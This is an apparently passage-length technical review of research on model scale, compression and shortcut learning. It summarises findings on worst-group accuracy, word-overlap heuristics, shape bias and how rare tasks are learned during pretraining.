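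None of this shows that a larger model takes less memory in total. If a small model needs 4 bits per parameter, a model with ten times as many parameters would have to use less than 0.4 bits per parameter to take less memory, and ordinary quantization cannot go below 1 bit.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way around this limit by encoding how a model learned instead of its parameters. A sender wants a receiver to end up with a copy of a trained model, called the student:

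1. Both start with the same untrained student and the same random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of batches of text from it.
2. The sender also has a teacher, a model that is learning from real data. The sender uses it to choose a batch from the list, in such a way that the chosen batches are distributed like the teacher's own output.
3. The sender transmits only the number of the chosen batch. This takes few bits if the student already agrees with the teacher and more if it does not.
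4. Both train the student on that batch and repeat the process.

The compressed size of the student is the total length of these messages. It doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters, and it doesn't include the cost of random detail in the data. (In practice the researchers calculate the length without sending anything, because finding the right batch would take far too long.)

With this method, larger models reached the same loss with fewer total bits, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. This is the best support for Wilson's claim. But the larger models reach that loss earlier in training, and their code keeps growing as they learn more. In compute-optimal training, Qiu and colleagues found, as Finzi and colleagues had, that total information grew more slowly than the number of parameters, so information per parameter fell. Wilson's claim therefore holds for models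 with equal loss, but not for the larger models that developers train on more data.

Total information can also grow even with a strong preference for simple functions, because the added bits can describe real patterns. When Qiu and colleagues trained models on random strings, the models' codes stayed short, since there was nothing to learn. Models trained on text had the longest codes.

It is less clear that the larger model's function is simpler at equal loss. The size of a compressed file is only an upper limit on a model's complexity. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their larger models compress better partly because the method uses more computation on them. They suggest that one could compress small models further by using larger ones to encode their training data. In principle, a receiver who has rebuilt the large model could train a small one on its output, so describing the small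 model would take hardly any more bits than describing the large one.

The answer can change completely depending on how much computation the receiver may use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so its large network contains almost no information as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The paper proposes counting only the information that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. The short codes for larger models are good evidence that they need less information to reach a given loss, but the same function might have an equally short code in a smaller network.

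Most of this evidence also comes from one overlapping group of researchers. Wilson co-wrote the studies by Goldblum, Lotfi, Finzi and Qiu and their colleagues. The quantization studies from other groups test only how well models tolerate rounding.

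## Evidence that larger pretrained models rely less on shortcuts

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that larger networks could do worse on rare groups even while their average accuracy improved. Researchers who think that scale reduces reliance on easy features first had to account for this contrary result.

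### Why larger networks did worse on rare groups

The experiments used a correction called reweighting, which divides the loss on each example by its group's share of the training data. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land then count as much in total as all the landbirds on land. The experiments also used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs where the model has to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender is the shortcut, because very few of the blond people are men.

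On CelebA, the narrowest ResNet10 tested could not fit all the training images, but its worst-group accuracy on test images was 74.4%. ResNet10s wide enough to fit every training image scored below 40%. The Waterbirds experiment used a simple classifier trained on random combinations of the outputs of a pretrained ResNet18, which was left unchanged. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 combinations, but at best 57.6% with enough combinations to fit the training set perfectly.

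Reweighting increases the loss from errors on the rare groups. A small network has too little capacity to memorize those groups, so it has to use the core feature. A large network can fit all the training data in more than one way. It can use the shortcut for the majority and memorize the exceptions, or use the core feature and memorize the examples where that feature is unclear. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favors whichever solution needs less memorization.

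Their synthetic dataset has 3,000 training points, and the shortcut agrees with the label on 2,700 of them. The shortcut has very little noise, so a model that uses it has to memorize only about 300 points. The core feature is so noisy that even the best rule based on it gets about 16% of points wrong, which leaves about 480 to memorize. Using the shortcut therefore requires less memorization. If the groups were equal in size, the shortcut would have 1,500 exceptions, and using the core feature would require less memorization. When the researchers made the groups equal, the larger models had better worst-group accuracy.

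They also proved a version of this for linear models. Once a linear model can fit every example, training moves toward the solution with the smallest parameters that classifies all the examples by a fixed margin. Every memorized example makes the parameters larger. The squared size of the shortcut solution grows with the number of exceptions, while that of the core solution grows with the size of the whole training set. Reweighting doesn't change which solution has the smallest parameters, so it stops working in large models.

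In this case a preference for simple functions, meaning functions with small parameters, makes a model rely more on an easy feature. The proof shows that this preference has more influence once a model can fit all the training data, because the training loss no longer rules out the shortcut. It doesn't establish that the preference itself gets stronger with size.

When the researchers discarded majority examples from CelebA until all groups were equally large, larger networks did better both on average and in the worst group. Only 3.4% of the training images remained, yet a large network trained on them reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy.

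### Pretrained models under ordinary training

Reweighting requires labeling the groups in advance, but developers often don't know what the groups are. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training gave poor worst-group accuracy at every model size, below 50% on CelebA and around 56% on Waterbirds, so small models had no advantage over large ones.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ordinary training across many more models. They varied the depth of ResNet and VGG image networks, the width of ResNet18 and MobileNet (a small network for phones), and both the depth and width of BERT, a text model. They started some models from pretrained parameters and others from random ones, and trained nearly all of them until they fitted the training data.

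In these comparisons, the worst-group accuracy of pretrained models rose steadily with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and stayed about the same on two CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, worst-group error was about 18% lower for a pretrained ResNet152 than for a pretrained ResNet18. For models trained from random parameters, size made almost no difference on any dataset.

Even so, worst-group accuracy was low with ordinary training. Pham and colleagues list it as 39.5% on Waterbirds and 67.5% on MultiNLI. Group DRO, a method that uses group labels to minimize the loss on the worst group, had reached 84.6% and 77.7%.

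These results are compatible with Sagawa's, because the small models in the earlier experiments did well only when reweighting forced them to use the core feature. The earlier Waterbirds experiment also enlarged only the classifier, which recombined the outputs of the same pretrained ResNet18, whereas a pretrained ResNet152 has features that a ResNet18 may never have learned. When Pham and colleagues repeated the earlier setup with ordinary training, worst-group accuracy leveled off at around 50%.

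If so, the benefit of size should depend on the pretraining data. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) with networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million by their count). Some were convolutional and others were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. This is their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after ordinary fine-tuning:

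| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Convolutional, R50x1 | 23.5 | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| Convolutional, R101x1 | 42.5 | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| Convolutional, R50x3 | 211 | 60.3% | 80.5% |

In the last column, larger networks always did better. With the smaller pretraining dataset, there was no steady trend with size, and the largest convolutional network did worse than the other convolutional networks. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of transformers also differed in how the developers altered images during pretraining, and the tiny transformer was too small to fit all the Waterbirds training images.

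Ghosal and colleagues also tested the use of the background directly, by pasting the same bird onto land and onto water. The base transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k gave the same answer for 93.9% of the pairs, compared with 71.9% for the one pretrained on ImageNet-1k. (Its advantage still depended on having some minority examples to learn from.)

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned newer image networks and BERT. They found that larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable class balancing, which evens out the labels, such as blond and non-blond, without using information about groups.

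No single balancing method worked well in every case. Sampling the rarer class more often made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training on CelebA, probably because the few blond men appeared so often that the network overfitted to them. Discarding examples from the larger class worked well on CelebA but hurt performance on Waterbirds, where it removed many of the already rare landbirds on water. The advice to use a larger pretrained model therefore depends on conditions that Pham and colleagues didn't test.

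### Word overlap in three language tasks

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, provide the most detailed evidence from language. They studied one shortcut, the rule that two texts with the same words must match in meaning, in three tasks:

- For inference, they trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS.
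- For paraphrase detection, they trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora and tested on PAWS, where word order can change the meaning. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" use the same words but ask different things.
- For reading comprehension, they trained on SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. Annotators then rewrote questions to reuse the passage's words, which gave a new test set of 365 examples called ALSQA.

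Each test contains examples where the overlap rule gives the right answer and exceptions where it doesn't. The researchers measured the gap by subtracting accuracy on the exceptions from accuracy on the other examples, so a model that always follows the rule has a gap of 100 points. They used BERT and two similar pretrained models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and took the median of six runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

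| Task | Model | Gap after 1 epoch | Gap after 6 epochs | Accuracy on exceptions after 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | BERT-base | 93.7 | 18.5 | 43.5% |
| Inference | BERT-large | 63.5 | 14.6 | 68.0% |
| Inference | RoBERTa-base | 89.7 | 21.2 | 76.8% |
| Inference | RoBERTa-large | 18.4 | 4.2 | 92.4% |
| Paraphrase | RoBERTa-base | 84.4 | 68.2 | 21.9% |
| Paraphrase | RoBERTa-large | 76.0 | 70.9 | 23.9% |
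| Paraphrase | ELECTRA-base | 71.8 | 54.4 | 35.1% |
| Paraphrase | ELECTRA-large | 74.5 | 51.7 | 42.0% |
| Reading | ELECTRA-base | 37.1 | 35.9 | 54.6% |
| Reading | ELECTRA-large | 18.1 | 18.8 | 72.3% |

The effect of size is large in inference and reading. In paraphrase detection it is small, and in two of the four comparisons the larger model has the wider gap (RoBERTa-large versus RoBERTa-base after six epochs, and ELECTRA-large versus ELECTRA-base after one). In both cases the larger model did better than the smaller one on the exceptions, but its advantage was even greater on the examples where the rule works.

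The gap can also shrink because a model gets worse on the examples where the shortcut works. Between the first and sixth epochs, BERT-base's accuracy rose from 3.6% to 43.5% on the HANS exceptions but fell from 97.3% to 62.0% on the other half. Its overall accuracy rose only from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 53%. It had stopped following the rule without learning much to replace it. RoBERTa-large, by contrast, had learned this part of HANS, with 96% accuracy overall.

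Most of these changes did not show up in ordinary test scores. After one epoch, RoBERTa-large scored only 1.9 points higher than RoBERTa-base on the standard MultiNLI test, but its gap on HANS was 71 points smaller. Someone who stopped training when the standard score leveled off could easily end up with a model that still followed the overlap rule.

Longer training helped most in natural language inference. In reading comprehension, it made almost no difference to the models in the table, and when Bandel and colleagues trained RoBERTa to pick out the answer in the passage, the gap grew slightly with more training. They suggest that the better models had already stopped relying on the rule partway through the first epoch. ELECTRA-large's gap was indeed wider partway through that epoch than at its end.

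To find the source of the larger models' advantage, the researchers tested them before any fine-tuning. They took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training data and ranked them by the average probability three GPT-2 models assigned them. Then they measured perplexity on the most and least probable fifths. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model's prediction is split between at each position.

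BERT-large had 4% lower perplexity than BERT-base on the probable sentences and 15% lower on the improbable ones. For RoBERTa, the differences were 8% and 33%. Among the smallest BERT models, increasing size helped about equally on both kinds of sentence, so the greater improvement on improbable sentences appeared only in larger models.

Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger models learn more from unusual text in pretraining, and that this skill later helps them learn from the few training examples that break the overlap rule. The first claim has direct support, but the second is plausible and untested, since a model can be better at both predicting rare sentences and HANS without one causing the other.

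### Gaps that remain as models grow

Worst-group accuracy can rise just because a model gets better at everything, so to show that a larger model relies less on a shortcut, it helps to check whether the worst group catches up with the average. Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022) checked this in an appendix to *AGRO*, their paper on a method for finding groups with many errors. They fine-tuned several language models on MultiNLI with ordinary training and concluded that larger size and better pretraining raise both average and worst-group accuracy but leave the gap between them unchanged.

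Their own numbers don't fit this conclusion very well:

| Model | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.8% | 65.9% | 17.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.0% | 77.3% | 9.7 |
| DeBERTa-base | 87.0% | 84.8% | 2.2 |
| DeBERTa-large | 90.9% | 80.6% | 10.2 |

The first three models are "base" models with different pretraining, and the gap between their average and worst-group performance shrinks from 17 points to about 2. Only the last two rows compare different sizes of the same model family, DeBERTa. The larger DeBERTa did better on average but about four points worse on the worst group, so the gap grew.

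I would be wrong to build much on a single pair, however.

 Changing the batch size, the number of examples per training step, moved RoBERTa-base's worst-group accuracy by almost as much, from 73.8% to 77.3%.

In other results, the gap narrows as models grow. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the Waterbirds gap in Ghosal's experiments fell from about 18 points for the tiny transformer to 7.5 for the base one. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) introduced ViT-22B, at the time the largest vision transformer, and tested it on CelebA with a simple classifier on top of the unchanged network. ViT-22B was more accurate than smaller transformers for both men and women, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups was smaller.

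A model can also improve on average, and even in every known group, while getting worse on particular examples. This is hard to detect because two copies of BERT-base fine-tuned with different random seeds disagree on about 8% of MultiNLI examples. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues therefore pretrained ten copies of BERT at each of five sizes, fine-tuned every copy five times on each task, and calculated how often models of each size got each example right (*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, 2021).

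Some examples will still seem to get worse by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers formed two groups of models, each half small and half large, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. They then counted how many more examples got worse when they compared small models with large ones. From BERT-mini, with 4 layers, to BERT-large, with 24, accuracy fell on at least 4% of MultiNLI examples, while overall accuracy rose by 10 points. Across three tasks, this lower bound ranged from 1% to 4%.

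Wrong labels partly explain why small models beat large ones on some MultiNLI examples. Zhong and colleagues checked examples that the small models almost always got right and the large ones almost always got wrong, and judged 66% of the labels correct, compared with 86% for other examples. The small models were still really better on many examples. They might have gotten some of these right through a shortcut that happens to work, but the researchers could find no pattern. The result shows that larger models aren't better on every example, but it isn't evidence that they use more shortcuts.

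### Shape and texture in large vision models

Image networks often recognize objects by texture, such as fur or skin, while people rely on shape. Texture is a shortcut because it fails when an object's surface changes. Researchers test for reliance on texture with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

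Most image models score 20–30% on shape bias, the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture, and people score 96%. ViT-22B reached 87%, the highest score for any vision model at the time. It differs from the usual models in its training data as well as its size, so scale may not be the only reason it relies less on texture, the easy feature. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) found no relationship between shape bias and the number of parameters in a set of pretrained models. A tiny transformer with about a fifth of the parameters of ResNet50 scored slightly higher, 29% against 26%.

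Training data and method have their own clear effect on how much models rely on shortcuts. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared ordinary image classifiers with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Shape bias was 7 points higher with CLIP for one architecture and 12 points for the other. The captions may be part of the reason. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still relied mostly on texture, but adding language guidance during training shifted them toward shape.

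Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise without any improvement in recognizing shapes. If a model matches the shape on 40 images and the texture on 40, its shape bias is 50%. If it still matches the shape on 40 but the texture on only 20, its shape bias rises to 67%. *FlexiViT* (2022) found that transformers using larger image patches had higher shape bias mainly because they were worse at recognizing texture.

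Later work found faults in the images too. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background and kept it only inside the object's outline. This change shouldn't affect a measure of how well a model processes shape, but it raised the scores of ordinary models about as much as special training against texture had raised scores on the original images. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that the textures in some of the images contain recognizable outlines, so an answer that counts as texture may come from shape. The gap between 25% and 87% is probably too large to be only an artifact, but we can't tell from it how much of the change is due to size.

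### Shortcuts in more recent models

Most comparisons by size date from 2020 to 2024 and use models that are now small, but work from 2025 and 2026 shows that shortcuts persist. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) placed objects at different sizes and positions on various backgrounds. They found that most of the pretrained image models they tested relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the center. A model may therefore seem to ignore the background in a test like Waterbirds but still use it when the object is harder to see.

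Simple shortcuts remain the most harmful. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that models under ordinary training relied almost entirely on cues such as background brightness or a watermark. The harm was smaller when the shortcut was a more complex feature, such as gender in CelebA.

Models that handle both images and text also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two such models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on examples of many different shortcuts. Both became more accurate on kinds of shortcut that were not in the fine-tuning data, but less accurate on normal examples. According to the paper, the drop may have occurred because shortcuts had contributed to the models' high scores on normal examples.

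Theory gives a reason to expect such a trade-off. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a form of linear regression, that relying on a shortcut can lower the error on test data from the same source as the training data. When it does, improving average performance need not reduce a model's reliance on the shortcut, whatever the model's size.

None of these recent results compares small and large models with the same pretraining, so they don't overturn the earlier trend. That trend is best established for fine-tuned models with extensive pretraining, on Waterbirds and on word overlap in natural language inference. It is weaker for paraphrases and absent on CelebA in Pham's experiments. Larger language models also follow some shortcuts in prompts more than smaller ones do.

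## Why larger models learn rarer and more complex tasks

Bandel and colleagues suspected that larger models handle exceptions to a shortcut better because they learn more from unusual text, but they did not explain why size would help. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a larger network has room for both common, simple tasks and rare ones. On this account, the common and simple tasks take up most of a small network, and further training on them keeps erasing what the network has learned about rare ones.

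### Loss that more data cannot remove

A small model might do worse than a large one only because it learns more slowly, in which case more data would close the gap. Huang and colleagues argue that data can't always do this. They start from a standard formula for a language model's loss,

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *L*₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. With unlimited data the last term disappears, but *A*/*N*^α remains, so every model size has a floor. A large enough model gets below a small model's floor with a finite amount of data.

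The paper uses this to define two kinds of advantage that a large model can have after compute-optimal training:

- The advantage is "learnable via data scaling" if the small model has a higher loss after its own compute-optimal training, but would overtake the large one with unlimited data.
- It is "learnable via model scaling" if the small model's loss would stay higher, by more than some small margin, even with unlimited data.

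The exponents determine where one kind gives way to the other. Huang and colleagues put α at about 0.46 and β at about 0.51. If developers divide their compute so as to minimize the formula, the data term comes to α/β times the parameter term. The large model's avoidable loss is then about 1.9 × *A*/*N*^α, while a small model with unlimited data has only *A*/*N*^α, with its own smaller *N*. With these values, a model more than about four times as large gets below the small model's floor. (The paper compares α with a separate exponent of 0.34 for compute-optimal training, but the conclusion doesn't need this comparison.)

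Huang and colleagues call the argument phenomenological, because the power law may not hold with unlimited data. The argument also doesn't show what the small model fails to learn, since its extra loss could come from slightly worse predictions across all text.

### Which features fit in a narrow network

To find out what small models miss, the researchers trained networks on a mixture of up to 32 regression tasks. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and the answer for each task depends on a few fixed combinations of these numbers, called the task's features. No two tasks share a feature. A feature's strength, λ, is the amount of variation in the answer it accounts for. Complex tasks spread their signal over more features. The network reduces the input to *N* numbers, where *N* is its width, and a separate linear readout for each task turns these into an answer.

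Leaving out a feature adds λ to the error whenever its task comes up. If the task makes up a share π of the examples, the average loss rises by

*u* = π × λ,

which Huang and colleagues call the feature's utility. Each unit of width can hold one feature, so a network of width *N* gets the lowest loss by keeping the *N* features with the highest utility. The paper proves that this is the best solution.

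For example, suppose that a common task makes up 92% of the data and a rare one 8%, and that each has four features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16:

| Feature | Strength | Utility in the common task | Utility in the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.920 | 0.080 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.230 | 0.020 |
| Third | 1/9 | 0.102 | 0.009 |
| Fourth | 1/16 | 0.058 | 0.005 |

A network of width 3 keeps the first three features of the common task, which capture 96% of that task's signal and none of the rare task's. At width 4, the network adds the rare task's first feature, because its value of 0.080 is larger than the 0.058 of the common task's fourth feature. This one feature carries 70% of the rare task's signal. The fifth unit adds the common task's fourth feature.

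The network of width 3 fails to learn the rare task even though it could represent most of it. If it were trained on the rare task alone, it would capture 96% of that task too. It would also learn the rare task's first feature if the rare task made up slightly more than 10% of the data, because that feature would then overtake the common task's third.

Complexity has a similar effect to rarity. If the rare task's signal were spread evenly over its four features, each would have a utility of about 0.028. The common task would then take the first four units, and the network would need a width of 8 to learn the whole rare task.

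In the experiments, the loss on each task closely matched the loss predicted from the utilities. Only the wider networks learned tasks that made up as little as 0.25% of the data. Training ten times longer, for a million steps, did not help narrow networks with the tasks they had missed. Their loss on those tasks stayed near that of a model that always predicts the average. When every task had a single feature, networks learned tasks starting with the most common, and the number of tasks each network learned was almost exactly its width.

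They also made some tasks more complex than others. Frequency alone then no longer predicted the order of learning, and a model could learn a strong feature of a rare task before a weak feature of a more common one. Utility still predicted the losses well.

### How common tasks erase rare ones

The utility rule identifies the best solution for each width, but training still has to find it. When a task makes up 0.25% of the data, the network sees hundreds of other examples between one example of that task and the next.

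A task's gradient gives the parameter change that would lower its loss fastest. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined gradient of the common tasks is at most 2√(λ₁δ), where λ₁ is the highest utility among their features and δ is the total utility of the common features that the network has not yet captured. In the example above, if the network uses all its width on the common task, δ is 0.39 with one unit, 0.06 with three and zero with four. The upper limit on the common task's gradient therefore falls from 1.2 to 0.46 and then to zero.

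The paper illustrates how common examples erase what a network learns from rare ones, using a network with one unit. The unit can align with a common feature, a rare feature or something in between. A rare example turns it slightly toward the rare feature, and each common example turns it part of the way back. For small angles, each common example multiplies the angle by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. If η is 0.01, 82% of the turn remains after ten common examples, but only 13% after a hundred. With two units, one learns the common task and the other learns the rare task, which is no longer erased.

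In a wider network, the rare feature competes with the weakest common feature the network has kept. At width 3 in the example, that feature has a utility of 0.102, so training on the common task undoes any progress toward the rare feature, whose utility is 0.080. At width 4, the weakest common feature has a utility of 0.058, so the rare feature replaces it.

If this account is right, the time between rare examples should matter even when their total number stays the same. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding examples of the rarest task for a fixed number of steps, up to 1,280, and then adding enough of them in one batch to restore the task's overall frequency.

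In narrow networks, the signal for the rare task rose after each injection but fell almost to zero before the next. Wide networks kept much more of the signal and added to it with each injection. By the end of training, longer gaps between injections had weakened the rare-task signal at every width, but far more in narrow networks, while the common tasks were largely unaffected.

Some loss is expected at every width, because one step on hundreds of examples teaches a network less than hundreds of separate steps. The difference between widths is therefore the stronger evidence for erasure. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and Qiu, 2026) reports a similar result for a small language model pretrained on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned on Spanish. A model with little capacity left could not learn more without losing earlier knowledge, even with a method that otherwise nearly eliminated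 forgetting.

### Rare tasks in language-model pretraining

Huang and colleagues then pretrained versions of OLMo, a family of open language models, at five sizes from about 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with examples of one of two invented tasks.

Both tasks use 100 ordinary tokens, each assigned a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third token that indicates whether the first number is smaller than the second. In "Address analyze pony", for example, "pony" stands for true. In modular addition, the third token is the one whose number equals the sum of the first two numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers kept half of them for testing, so a model can't pass the test by memorizing the training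 pairs.

Task frequency ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or from roughly a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than small models did and reached high accuracy on the test pairs. On modular addition, only larger models trained on the task often enough showed grokking, in which a model first fits its training examples and learns the general rule much later.

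When the researchers injected the comparison task in groups, longer gaps between the groups also led to a higher loss on the task, even though the total number of examples was the same.

At 10 to 100 examples per batch, models with the same loss on ordinary text had about the same loss on the comparison task, regardless of size. Larger models differed only in needing less data to reach that loss. At one example per batch (one per roughly 4 million tokens), the small models stopped improving on the task one after another, while larger models with the same loss on ordinary text continued to improve. At this frequency, a larger model's advantage on the rare task is more than a side effect of predicting text better.

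The researchers also looked for interference in the gradients. They injected 100 comparison examples every 100 batches and measured gradients on the first-layer units that mattered most for the task. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Model | Gradient compared with the task's direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters | Whole batch, when it contains the task | 0.04 ± 0.04 |
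| 1 billion | Whole batch, when it contains the task | 0.08 ± 0.02 |
| 20 million | Ordinary text only | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 1 billion | Ordinary text only | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text moved these units along the task's direction by varying amounts, and the similarity for the whole batch varied widely even when the task was present. In the billion-parameter model, ordinary text had almost no effect along that direction.

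This fits the account but doesn't fully test it. Unrelated directions tend to be closer to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions, so some of the difference would appear even if the larger model had not learned the common tasks any better. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure the size of a gradient, so it can't test the theorem's prediction that common-task gradients get smaller.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues had already found a similar cutoff for facts in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They trained Pythia models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Models below a certain size learned almost none of the biographies, and models just above it learned most of them. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model had near-zero accuracy on them even after training on each one about 3,000 times.

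Gu and colleagues' explanation closely resembles the utility rule. They argue that a model with limited capacity gets a lower loss by using that capacity on web text until the biographies appear often enough to be worth storing. They found that randomly discarding some biographies could help a model learn more of them in total, because each remaining one appeared more often.

But larger models don't always cope better with scarce examples. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models of 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters and removed 90% of the training signal for responding to check. They measured the resulting delay by how much further the loss on other positions had to fall before the model reached a given level of skill. The delay was 0.29 to 0.49 nats and changed by at most 0.03 nats for each tenfold increase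 in size.

The two findings are compatible. Check occurs on about 7% of boards, so even a tenth of those examples is thousands of times more frequent than one in 4 million tokens. Huang and colleagues also found no separate effect of model size at higher frequencies. Marosi and Antal found that chess models learn much of this skill from other positions, whereas models learn nothing about an invented code from ordinary text.

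Huang and colleagues say their mechanism is one part of the explanation, alongside what a model can represent and how efficiently it uses data. They did not test models larger than 4 billion parameters, or models trained on far more data than is compute-optimal. They also chose frequencies close to those of tasks that OLMo learns in ordinary pretraining, so more extreme frequencies could give different results. Their evidence on complexity comes only from the regression networks, because they found no good way to measure the complexity of a natural task.

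### The same order at every size

The formula for utility doesn't include width, so the features have the same ranking in a wide network as in a narrow one trained on the same data. The wide network learns more of the lower-ranked features. In this setting, a larger network can therefore learn rare and complex features even though its preference for common and simple ones is just as strong.

Different language models also seem to learn skills in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 simple tasks through the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned copying early, then tasks such as changing a word's form, and multistep problems late. The order in which models first reached 80% accuracy on the tasks had an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. The correlation was much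 weaker when the threshold was a percentage of each model's own best score, so the shared order concerns when a skill becomes reliable, not when a model starts to improve.

The most direct evidence on shortcuts comes from Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, which shares an author with the work on rare tasks. They asked OLMo-2 models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can answer by comparing the areas, or it can use a shortcut, either choosing the country it has seen more often in training or always choosing the country in the same position in the question.

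At all four sizes, the models first favored the more frequent country and then the country in a particular position. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters kept using the position shortcut through the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model began to compare areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. On some of the other comparisons that Chan and colleagues tested, even the largest model struggled to learn the correct method.

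Adding more examples of the task had a similar effect to making the model larger. Chan and colleagues trained 163-million-parameter models on natural text with some correct comparisons added. When these made up 0.01% of the data, the models kept using the position shortcut. At 0.1%, they moved from the shortcut to the correct answer, and at 1%, they learned the correct answer without using the shortcut first.

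The utility theorem doesn't cover this kind of competition. In the regression experiments, each task has its own features and answers, but in Waterbirds the background and the bird predict the same label, so a network that uses the background has little error left to reduce by learning about the bird. The exceptions to a shortcut may behave like a rare task, but Huang and colleagues don't prove that they do.

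Real language models may retain even low-ranked features to some degree. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, distinguish networks that store only the most frequent features from networks that use overlapping directions to store many more features than they have dimensions. They report that four families of open language models are of the second kind. In their toy version of such a network, greater width reduces the overlap, and the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to width. A small model might therefore store a rare feature but be unable to use it reliably because other features interfere too much.

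## How pretraining changes which features are easy to use

A pretrained network could rely less on shortcuts for two reasons. Pretraining might weaken the network's preference for easy features, or it might leave that preference unchanged and make the core feature easier to use. Most of the evidence fits the second explanation, but little of it rules out the first.

### The cost of using a feature

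Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work out the second explanation for a very simple network. It gives each input feature a weight, which it computes by multiplying numbers from two layers, and adds up the weighted features. Many sets of weights usually fit the fine-tuning data. The paper proves that an idealized form of gradient descent ends at the set with the lowest total penalty, and that the penalty on each feature can depend on pretraining. In one limiting case the total is

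Σ *b*ᵢ² / |*p*ᵢ|,

where *p*ᵢ is the weight of feature *i* after pretraining and *b*ᵢ is its weight after fine-tuning. Features that mattered in pretraining are therefore cheap to use again.

For example, suppose a core feature and a shortcut have the same value in every fine-tuning example, so that any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data. If *p* is 1 for the core feature and 4 for the shortcut, the solution with the smallest penalty puts 0.2 on the core feature and 0.8 on the shortcut. If pretraining had instead produced a *p* of 4 for the core feature and 1 for the shortcut, minimizing the same kind of penalty would put 0.8 on the core feature.

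Pretraining doesn't always have this effect. The penalty also depends on how large the parameters are at the start of each stage, and in two other limiting cases it doesn't depend on pretraining at all. In one of these it favors solutions that use few features, and in the other it favors solutions that spread the weight over many. Between the extremes, a network can favor both pretrained features and solutions with few features, but Anguita and colleagues prove that it can't do both at full strength. They also pretrained a ResNet on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two. The scale of the initial parameters affected its accuracy broadly as the theory predicts.

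### Learning from a few counterexamples

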